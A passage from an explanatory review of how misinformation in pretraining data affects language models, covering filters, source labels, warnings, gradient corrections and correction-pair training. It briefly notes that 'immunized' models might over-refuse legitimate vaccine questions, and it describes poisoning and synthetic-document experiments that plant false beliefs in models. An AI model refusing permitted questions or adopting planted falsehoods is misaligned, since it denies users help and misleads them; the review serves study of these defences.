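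The experiment measured how favorable the answers were, not whether they were false. As in *Layer of Truth*, the extra training text was far more concentrated than a web collection. The result therefore shows that state-scripted articles can change a model's answers, but not how much the 1.64% in CulturaX changes them. Waight and colleagues also found that models were more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a comparison that covered 37 countries according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026). This is a correlation, and other differences between languages could contribute to it.

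The amount of state media varies greatly between languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured it in FineWeb, another open collection. State outlets supplied 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under government control supplied 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the collection.

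Among English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, partly because many independent outlets began to block the programs that collect web pages. These figures use a monitoring group's 2025 classification of outlets. Under its 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%. Publishers who withhold reliable text can change the balance of a collection even if nobody adds propaganda. Li, Haider and colleagues tested the effect on answers only through retrieval, where articles from a country's state media moved answers about disputed territories towards that country's claims.

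Li, Haider and colleagues found that state outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb's multilingual version, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two studies used different methods as well as different collections. The first counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while the second looked for matching text on any site. A blocklist of state media addresses would miss copies on other sites.

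### How much a filter can miss

The medical study suggests that even a filter that catches 99% of false text could leave enough to make a model's output more harmful. If false vaccine articles made up 0.1% of a collection, such a filter would reduce them to about 0.001%, and Alber and colleagues still found more harmful output at that proportion. They did not establish a safe level.

A filter's overall catch rate is also a poor guide to the balance of true and false pages on a particular subject. In the coughing example, a filter that removed 90% of the false pages and none of the true ones would leave 90 false pages and 100 true ones, for a poison ratio of 0.47. But pages that debunk a myth usually repeat it, so a crude filter might remove many of them too. If it removed half of the true pages, the ratio would be 0.64. A developer could find such cases by counting the true and false pages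 that remain on important questions.

None of these experiments can show how much misinformation would be tolerable in the training data of a current commercial model. Alber and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 105 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining alone used more than 50 times as many. A larger model may have learned the true answer from many more sources, but it may also learn rare false claims more easily. Commercial models also go through extensive post-training, which could suppress some false answers.

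The planted text was also unusually consistent. A single model wrote all the false medical articles, and in *Layer of Truth* each question had only one wrong answer, repeated in hundreds of passages. Krestnikov's results suggest that consistent errors do more harm than the scattered mistakes of many authors, and real misinformation includes both kinds.

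## How web filters work, and what removing text does to a model

Most web filters, including those used for Olmo 3, are designed to remove junk rather than false claims. They still affect what a model learns about disputed subjects, because they discard most of the web. Researchers measure a filter's effect by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing the two. They have tested filters for quality and for dangerous subjects this way, but no published large training run appears to have filtered its text by whether it was true.

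### Filtering methods

The simplest filters are fixed rules. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) distinguishes rules for whole documents from rules for single lines. A document rule might drop every page with fewer than three sentences, and a line rule might drop any line that contains the word "javascript". Such rules take little compute, but they are crude. The makers of FineWeb, an open collection of 15 trillion tokens, drop a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. They found this cutoff by testing it on their own collection, but it probably also removes many poems, because their lines are often short.

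Rules about language and repetition work similarly. One program estimates how likely a page is to be in English and drops the page if the estimate is below a cutoff. Another splits the page into lines, paragraphs or short runs of words, and drops it if too many of them are identical. A third drops pages that don't contain at least two very common words, such as "the" and "with", which a list of product codes would lack.

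Developers also remove duplicates. A program turns each document into a short code and keeps one document per code. Changing a single word changes the code, so developers add methods that detect near-copies. Removing duplicates can affect what misinformation a model learns, because models tend to learn the more common claim. If 500 sites copy the same blog post about coughing, only one copy remains, but if 500 bloggers retell the myth in their own words, all 500 posts remain. The step also leaves fewer copies of a news agency's correction that 500 newspapers printed.

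A blocklist removes whole sites by address. It can target sites known for misinformation, but it removes their accurate pages along with the false ones.

Most large collections now also use a classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The developer chooses a small reference set of "good" text, such as Wikipedia articles, books or well-written answers to questions.
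2. A program converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content and style.
3. The developer trains a classifier to tell reference documents from ordinary web pages.
4. The classifier scores every web page, and the developer keeps the top-scoring share, such as the best 10%.

A perfect classifier of this kind would give a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

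where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding such a page in the reference set and p_web(x) the probability of finding it on the web at large. If pages like x are four times as common in the reference set as on the web, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Whether x is true does not enter the calculation.

Developers can also use a language model to score pages. One method measures perplexity, which is how badly a small model predicts the page's text. Very high perplexity suggests garbled text, and very low perplexity suggests boilerplate, so some developers keep the middle range. Another method uses a large model to grade pages. Grading the whole web this way would cost too much, so developers have the large model grade a sample and then train a small model to imitate it. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a labelled collection of 24 trillion tokens, reports that its small model handled 70 requests per second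 on one processor, compared with 1.4 for the original. A single grade also leaves out a lot of information about a page, and *propella-1* (2026) instead labels 18 properties, including commercial bias and depth of reasoning.

Reweighting changes how often a model sees each source without removing any text. OpenAI's GPT-3 is an early example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that filtered Common Crawl pages made up 82% of the available tokens (410 billion of 499 billion) but only 60% of the training text. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available tokens (3 billion) but 3% of the training text. The model went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times and saw less than half of the Common Crawl text. A correct Wikipedia article on heart attacks therefore counted about five times as much as it would have without reweighting.

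Developers can also change how much weight documents get during training. In *ToReMi*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) group documents by topic and track how well the model predicts each group. Early in training, they give more weight to topics that the model predicts badly, since it has the most to learn there. Later they give such topics less weight, assuming that whatever is still hard to predict is probably noise. When they scrambled the letters in every document about technology, a model with 124 million parameters scored 1.9% higher on a set of language tests with this method than with ordinary training. But unlike scrambled letters, a fluent, popular myth isn't hard to predict, so the method could even give it more weight.

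### What a quality score measures

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, that scores from a copy of GPT-3's quality filter did not match factuality ratings for news sources. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. OpenAI had trained the original to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random Common Crawl pages. A match would have suggested that filtering for well-written pages also removes some misinformation, without checking any claims.

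The scores depended on topic and style. Among opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points to its score, and using words such as "I" or "you" lowered it by 5.

Newer filters that imitate a large model's grades have a similar weakness. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examined the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used selection from FineWeb, and two similar filters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep every fact and add none. All three filters gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Roughly 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, rose from a score of 2 or lower to the usual passing score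 of 3. A customer's review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips went from 0.52 to 2.76 on the five-point scale.

Some of this comes from the large model whose grades the filter was trained to copy. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to grade 100 pages using the same instructions, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. The instructions award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and suitability for children, but not for accuracy. A model that follows them may still give a low grade to an obviously absurd page, but a clear lesson falsely claiming that coughing stops a heart attack could score well.

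Henriksson and colleagues let GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, define quality by creating its own labels for bad lines in 20,000 documents. The eight resulting groups of labels include formatting errors, spam, contact details, legal notices and offensive content, but none is for false statements.

A falsehood written like an encyclopedia entry is therefore more likely to get through a style filter than a careless post that happens to be right. It may also have more influence once it is in the training text, since Li and colleagues found that models favour formal writing.

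### A filter that checks for truth

Suppose a developer built a truth filter that catches 95% of false documents and wrongly removes only 5% of true ones. The developer applies it to 10,000 documents, of which 1% are false.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| **False (100)** | 95 | 5 |
| **True (9,900)** | 495 | 9,405 |

The filter removes 590 documents, of which 495 (84%) are true. True documents are so much more common than false ones that even a small error rate removes many of them. With the same error rates, most of the removed documents would be false only if false documents made up more than 5% of the collection.

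The filter still cuts the share of false documents from 1% to about 0.05%. Losing 5% of the true documents matters mainly because they probably would not be a random sample. The filter would tend to remove debunking pages and unfamiliar but correct findings.

The nearest thing to such a filter is an experiment in *AutoData*, by Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026). They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, count the incorrect factual claims, reasoning steps and reasoning errors in some of their documents. An AI agent then wrote rules for selecting documents, and the researchers tested each rule by training a model with 125 million parameters. Rules that used the three counts gave the best result. The model needed 0.95021 bits per byte to encode web text it had not seen, compared with 0.95037 for rules that used perplexity and 0.95181 for random selection. The difference between the first two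 is smaller than the variation among random selections. The experiment also doesn't show how much the count of false claims contributed, or whether it made the model's answers more accurate.

Two other projects address "factuality," but neither filters pretraining data for accuracy. Henriksson and colleagues mention an earlier effort that used GPT-3.5 to rank documents by factuality, among other qualities, but the ranking favored texts with many facts, regardless of whether they were correct. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) removes incorrect claims, but from the much smaller set of documents used to adjust a model after pretraining.

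### Models trained on filtered text

Quality filters clearly help when a developer can train on only part of the web. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) notes that a model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu performed about as well as one trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. The tests in such comparisons mostly cover school knowledge and common sense, which an "educational" filter also selects for.

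Filters also have drawbacks. In an early large comparison, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age of the text, its sources, and the strength of filters for quality and for toxic language. They found a trade-off between scores on standard tests and the risk of toxic output, and concluded that no single filter suits every purpose. Developers may also have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that is better at recognising it. This resembles BlueDot's warning about removing misinformation, though toxic language is a different problem from false claims. Longpre and colleagues also found that later training reduced the filters' effects but did not eliminate them.

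It is less obvious why classifier filters work. Nait Saada and colleagues investigated this by training models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective subsets of the web. Scores on a test of school science generally rose as the filter became stricter, but with most reference sets, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the reference text. That should not happen if the filters work by finding web pages similar to the reference set, which is the usual explanation.

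The paradox arises because the formula gives high scores to pages that are common in the reference set but rare on the web at large. The filter therefore excludes text that resembles ordinary web text, even when it comes from the reference set. In one experiment, the researchers used a filter to build a large "good" collection, then trained one model on all of it and another on text selected by a second round of filtering. The first model scored 50.1% and the second 53.8%. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding especially good text.

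Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether the classifier score measures quality in general. When they deliberately degraded text by shuffling its words, models trained on cleaner text often did better even on the shuffled text. Text sorted by classifier score did not show this pattern, which suggests to them that the score has more to do with style and subject matter than with general quality.

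If filters work by removing junk, they should help less on text that has already been filtered. Meng and colleagues tested two common filters, one that selects text with a classifier and one that uses perplexity, on ClimbMix, a collection that its makers had already filtered heavily. Models with 1.3 billion parameters scored slightly higher on 22 tasks when trained on a random sample than when trained on text selected by either filter, though the scores were noisy. The models trained on the random sample also predicted held-out text better, but that text came from ClimbMix too, which gave them an advantage.

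### Training on the unfiltered web

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that unfiltered text would produce the best model if computing power were no constraint. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
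| Not too repetitive | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three rules and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus duplicate removal and a classifier) | 2.1% |

They then trained models of different sizes on each version, going through the text many times if necessary, and judged them by how well they predicted text from three other collections. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long it trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered text eventually did better than those trained on text from any of the five filters.

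The amount of data explains part of this. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a large model soon exhausts. Mohri and colleagues tested this by enlarging the strictly filtered dataset to about 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results in the end.

Deliberately adding random strings of letters to the training data did little harm to larger models. Adding documents with shuffled words even helped, probably because "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled sentence about the capital of France. A model with 330 million parameters trained on the sample plus twice as much shuffled text performed better than one of the same size trained on the sample alone.

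Unfiltered text needs a great deal of computing to outperform filtered text. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to a collection of 240 trillion tokens that covers all of Common Crawl up to 2023. They project that unfiltered text would win there at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, or 1/2,000 of that amount, and cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

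The projection is uncertain. Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers, but both rest on samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and the full collection is 24,000 times as large. The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, and the models had no post-training. For now, the results support loosening filters as computing budgets grow but give developers little reason to stop filtering.

### The exception for factual errors

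Mohri and colleagues make an exception for misinformation, though their paper's title might suggest that it is harmless in a large enough model. They expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital.

Their own mathematics helps to show why false claims differ from junk. They analyse a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks, some of which could be junk. If the model has room for r patterns and the data contain ρ of them, its lowest possible error is

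noise + σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ,

where each σ measures how much one pattern matters for the predictions, from the largest to the smallest. A small model has to leave some patterns out. Once r is at least ρ, only the noise remains, so the junk takes nothing away from the useful tasks. But the proof assumes that the inputs for different tasks are completely distinct, so that the model can always tell which task it is facing.

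A model can usually recognise shuffled text after a few words, but not before the first word, and the extra shuffled text gave no advantage there. A well-written false page looks just like a true one, so the model can't recognise and ignore it. Its training data then contains conflicting answers to the same question.

Mohri and colleagues derive a formula for when a filter helps in this situation. Let P be the share of the relevant training text that gives the right answer, k_true the share of the correct text that the filter keeps, and k_false the share of the incorrect text that it keeps. The filter then lowers the model's penalty on the question by

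gain = −log(P + (1 − P) · k_false / k_true).

The gain is positive only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the incorrect text than of the correct text. It also depends heavily on P. The invented truth filter keeps 5% of false documents and 95% of true ones. If 99% of the text on a question is correct before filtering, the gain is about 0.01. In the example of 1,000 pages on coughing, 900 of which repeat the myth, P is 0.1, and the filter raises the share of correct text from 10% to 68%, a gain of about 1.9. But if it removed true and false pages on coughing at the same rate, because both quote the myth, the gain would be zero.

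So a lot depends on how often the web is wrong about a given question. Mohri and colleagues argue that seriously harmful falsehoods are fairly rare, citing a small count of web pages. They searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords matching questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and used GPT-5 mini to classify each page as supporting the correct answer, refuting it, or doing neither.

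| Exam subject | Supporting pages per question | Refuting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by at least 12 to 1 in each subject, which would put P above 0.9. According to the formula, even a perfect filter could gain little on such questions.

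These exam facts are a poor stand-in for contested claims. Many people have written false pages about vaccines, diets and elections, but few have a reason to do so about medical genetics terms. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, which made the search easier but favoured technical terms that mostly experts use. Keyword matching also misses false pages that avoid the technical term. In every subject, most of the pages found neither supported nor refuted the answer, so the ratios are based on only a few pages per question.

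A low overall rate of falsehood would not settle the question either, because false claims could cluster on a few subjects, as state-coordinated text did in the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues searched. A count of well-known myths and disputed news stories, like the one above, would show whether they do. The tests in the main experiments can't show this, because a model may become better at predicting text in general while also learning more myths. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the unfiltered web probably learn some inaccuracies.

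### Removing a whole subject

Filters work well when they target a subject rather than a falsehood. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 project by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, aimed to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The filter searched for about 6,000 specialist terms, and in the two-stage version a classifier then reviewed any document that contained at least two of them. Checking more than 400 million documents added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

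*Deep Ignorance* compares models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. The filtered models did little better than guessing on a test of the dangerous material, but scored about the same as the unfiltered model on most general tests. They still lagged behind the unfiltered model on the dangerous material after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of papers that the filter had removed.

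Models trained on the filtered data could still use the kind of information the filter removed if it was in the prompt. Given a paper's abstract along with the question, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Similarly, a filter against misinformation would not stop a chatbot from using misinformation it finds when it searches the web.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect from removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on general tests.

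Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on test documents written by language models, and a large model given written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, the filtered model's knowledge of weapons rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. For the same reason, a truth filter that did well on falsehoods written by a model might fail on those found on real web pages.

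False claims are harder to filter out than weapons research because true claims use the same vocabulary. "Coughing can stop a heart attack" and "Coughing can't stop a heart attack" contain almost the same words, so a list of terms would flag both. Separating them requires knowing which one is true, and new evidence may change the answer. The filter also has to distinguish pages that assert a claim from pages that quote it, joke about it or report that people once believed it.

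The two kinds of filter also differ in how much useful text they can safely remove. A weapons filter can remove harmless pages on neighbouring subjects, since the aim is for the model to know little about the whole area. If a truth filter removed everything about coughing and heart attacks, the model would have no myth to repeat but also no correction, and it might make something up. A truth filter therefore has to keep the true pages on the subjects where they are hardest to tell from the false ones.

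A developer could still combine the two approaches. A quick search for listed terms could find the pages on a few subjects where false claims are common, and a slower, more careful check could then examine only those pages. A smaller share of the removed documents would then be true. If the invented truth filter had the same error rates on the 1,000 coughing pages, it would remove 855 false pages and only 5 true ones. Its error rates would probably be higher there, because so many of the true pages quote the myth. The developer could measure them by having doctors check a sample of the removed pages before training begins.

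## Labelling or correcting doubtful text instead of removing it

A developer who can't reliably separate true pages from false ones can keep both and give the model information about them, such as a page's source or a note that its claims are false. This avoids losing the true pages that a truth filter would remove.

Keeping the false pages themselves may also help, because a model that has never seen the coughing myth may not recognise it when a user repeats it or a web search turns it up. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* that filtering removes particular claims but doesn't teach a model to reject false ones. They add that misinformation has recurring forms, such as vague appeals to "some experts" and questions that assume a false premise. A model learns these forms from many pages, so it would still learn them if a filter removed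 any single claim.

BlueDot's warning about removing too much misinformation rests on a similar idea, but Raza and colleagues did not test it. Testing it would require training one model on text without a set of myths and another on the same text with the myths included and labelled, then asking both about the myths. The first model might do well. If it knows enough about how the heart works, it could reject the coughing myth without having seen it.

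### Putting the source in front of the text

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, label each document with the website it came from. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model learns to use this line as context but is not trained to predict it. For the last 10%, the documents come without addresses, which prepares the model for ordinary questions. A model trained with addresses throughout scored 28.8% on a set of difficult science questions asked without one, compared with 42.7% after ordinary training.

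Ordinary training lowers the average of −log p(text). With source labels, the model instead lowers the average of

−log p(text | source),

where p(text | source) is the probability it gives to the text once it has seen the address. Some invented numbers show why this could help with conflicting claims. Suppose that 75 of 100 pages on coughing come from wellness blogs and 69 of those repeat the myth, while 25 come from hospitals and only one of those does. As in the first example of this kind, 70 of the 100 pages are wrong, and a model that can't see the source has an average penalty of about 0.61. A model that can see it gives the myth a probability of 92% on blogs and 4% on hospital sites, which lowers the penalty to about 0.25.

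The model therefore benefits from learning which kind of site makes which claim, but the formula does not favour the hospitals. When a question has no address attached, the model may use the overall figure of 70%, so the developer still has to steer it towards the better sources.

Gao and colleagues tried such steering by putting a web address in front of each test question. Their model answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address also made the model's text less toxic. Even made-up addresses such as factquizmaster.com improved the average score slightly.

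Labelling also made training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens with labels, matched the average score of one trained on 240 billion tokens without them. After replacing the addresses with meaningless codes, Gao and colleagues concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

These are mostly tests of general knowledge and common sense. Only TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, and the score there rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. With 817 questions, that difference could be due to chance, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. The model trained on 240 billion tokens without labels scored 37.8%, so any real gain may come from better learning in general rather than knowledge of the sources.

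### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label on pages from FineWeb-Edu: the full web address, a quality score, and the page's topic and format. Only the address sped up learning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with addresses did as well after 60 billion tokens as one trained without labels did after 100 billion. This advantage appeared when the prompt included five worked examples but not when it contained only the question, perhaps because the model needs a longer text to infer what kind of source it comes from.

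Adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' method, with its separate final stage, and found no improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models and scoring software could explain this.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, changes the finding about quality scores. The first study used whole-number scores, which took only three values because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score 3 or more. *Beyond URLs* used scores in steps of a tenth of a point, and these sped up learning about as much as addresses did. The finer scores still measure educational value, not accuracy.

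Neither study included a test of misconceptions, so these results say little about whether labels make answers more truthful.

### Learning which source to trust

Source labels would be more useful if a model could learn from a source's record how much to trust its next claim. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context*. They made up 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions, each agreeing with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the other 20.

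| How often the unsourced text agreed with TechNews | How often GPT-3 repeated TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 didn't follow the outlets in proportion to their accuracy. When an outlet was right three times out of four, the model's answers matched it more than nine times out of ten. However, the model only had to repeat a description. Some early trials where it had to behave like the chatbot were inconclusive.

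Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record changes how much a model later learns from it. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote sentences stating which alias belonged to whom. Each sentence contained one of two random strings of letters, which served as the sources. In the first stage of training, the model also saw questions and answers about the people, which always agreed with the sentences containing one string and contradicted those containing the other. If a sentence with the reliable string identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, for example, the answers described xyz as a queen.

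In the second stage, the model was trained on sentences about new aliases, without accompanying questions and answers. It later answered questions about these people better if the reliable string had introduced them. The difference was small but statistically significant in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

A good record can also make a source's mistakes more harmful. In one version, 5% of the reliable string's statements were false and 5% of the unreliable string's were true. The model then relied more on the reliable string's false statements than on the unreliable string's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training text showed which were right. A false claim on a normally trustworthy website might do more damage for the same reason.

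When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the person behind an alias, it did better with a new string than with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. They also stress that they used only toy datasets.

A later experiment on a much larger model found little effect from how credible a source looks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning to train Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model, on machine-written documents that all presupposed a chosen claim. The model adopted the claim just as readily whether the documents attributed it to well-known institutions, believable invented ones or nobody in particular. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the training's effect on some tests. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models favour formal text, although the rewriting also made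 the documents vaguer.

The experiments contradict each other less than they seem to, because the models had different evidence about their sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model could compare each source with other text on the same people. In the Llama experiment, tens of thousands of documents agreed with one another, and nothing in them showed that one institution had a better record than another. A source's reputation may matter little when sources don't disagree. Sources on the real web do disagree, but far less neatly than the two strings of letters that stood for sources in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment.

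### Warnings in the training text

The most direct label is a statement that a document is false. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a one-sentence warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. The researchers normally trained each model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

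The warnings weakened the model's belief in only the most implausible claims, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square. They made little or no difference to subtler falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. But when the researchers showed the model a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily found the warning and recognised the document as false. More conspicuous wording, including one warning that the document came from "Makebelievistan", didn't help.

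One change did prevent the model from adopting the claims. The researchers wrote conversations instead of documents and began each with an instruction that gave the false story, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer treated the story as true. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training affected only how the model plays a role. The model may also have learned less because it could copy the story from the instruction. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of a document.

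Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, also found that warnings fail, in tests on Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters. One of the test claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Warnings before and after each document said the events were entirely imaginary, but the trained models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman also reports an earlier finding by Mayne and colleagues that a model trained on examples of misconduct labelled as forbidden adopts the misconduct almost as often as one trained on the same examples without labels.

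### Changing what the model learns from a page

Penman's remedy leaves the text unlabelled and instead alters the gradient, the change to the model's adjustable numbers that the training program calculates from each text. Goggles, a set of small additional networks, adds a correction to it:

adjusted gradient = g + r,

where g is the gradient from the text and r is the correction. The aim is for the model to learn what the document claims and, at the same time, that the claims are fictional.

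Penman first has to train Goggles to produce the right corrections. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a document together with a note that it is fictional, and answers questions about it. A second copy, the student, trains on the document without the note. Goggles learns corrections that reduce

D(questions about the document) + D(unrelated questions),

where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the desired ones. The first term moves the student towards the teacher's answers, and the second keeps the rest of its knowledge as it was. This took about 12 hours on 16 high-end processors. Penman could then apply the finished Goggles to documents on new subjects.

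The table shows the share of answers that treated the planted content as false.

| Planted content | No warning | Warnings | Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

Penman gives an overall figure of about 91% for Goggles, though the four results in the table average 88%. Warnings did no better overall than leaving the documents unmarked. Scores on TruthfulQA and on a test of graduate-level science stayed about the same with Goggles, and the model's knowledge of real facts around the invented ones barely changed.

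Penman tested only this one model and trained a small add-on to it rather than the whole network, so the method's value in pretraining is unknown. The method also fails if the later training changes the model in smaller steps than those used to prepare Goggles. The developer still has to choose which documents to treat this way, because Goggles doesn't check whether a claim is true. If the developer chose a correct page by mistake, Goggles would presumably teach the model that the page is fiction.

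A simpler method did as well or better on the two claims where Penman tried it. While the model trained on the false documents, it also learned to answer questions about them like a teacher that treated them as fictional. It then rejected the Sheeran claim 95% of the time and the invented dentist 100%. However, every new subject needs its own questions and answers, whereas Goggles needs none after the initial training.

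### Pairs of false claims and corrections

Raza and colleagues also train models on answers, but they use real misinformation and no long false documents. They took 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checkers and paired each with a correction. They call this "immunization", by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened germ. The corrections made up 5% of the data in a round of post-training, and the rest was ordinary questions with true answers. They describe the 5% as a share of tokens, but 1,611 is exactly 5% of the 32,220 examples, so the share of tokens may have differed.

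The researchers tested four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. On average, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the rejection rate for 200 new false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell by only half a point. The researchers then varied the dose for one model, Mistral-7B.

| Share of corrections | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
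|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Raza and colleagues recommend that false claims make up 5% to 10% of a small post-training set, since a larger share adds little and reduces the model's general knowledge. This recommendation doesn't imply that 5% of a pretraining collection should be false claims.

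In another test, they trained a model only on health corrections. It rejected 84.2% of false claims about health, 68.5% about science and 61.8% about politics. They take this as a sign that the model learned to recognise patterns of misinformation as well as individual claims.

The immunized model may also have learned to say "false" more often. Raza and colleagues report how many false claims the models rejected but not how many true ones, and a model that rejected everything would score 100%. They acknowledge that an immunized model might refuse legitimate questions, such as ones about vaccines. Its higher score on TruthfulQA doesn't rule out this tendency, since that test also tends to reward denials. Testing it on true claims that sound suspicious would help show whether it judges claims better or just denies more of them.

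The study also lacks a comparison with models trained only on the ordinary questions. The "untrained" row is the original model, so some of the gain could come from further training on question answering. The increase with the dose of corrections suggests that they contributed, at least to the rejection rate. But Raza and colleagues describe their case as mainly conceptual and leave larger tests to future work.

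### Why corrections may work where warnings fail

Both methods show the model a false claim and tell it that the claim is false. They differ in what the model has to predict. When it trains on a false document with a warning, the penalty is

−log p(false document | warning),

which falls as the false sentences become more likely. With a correction pair, the part of the penalty that teaches the response is

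−log p(correction | false claim),

which falls as the correction becomes more likely. In the first case, the model practises stating the myth. In the second, it practises answering it.

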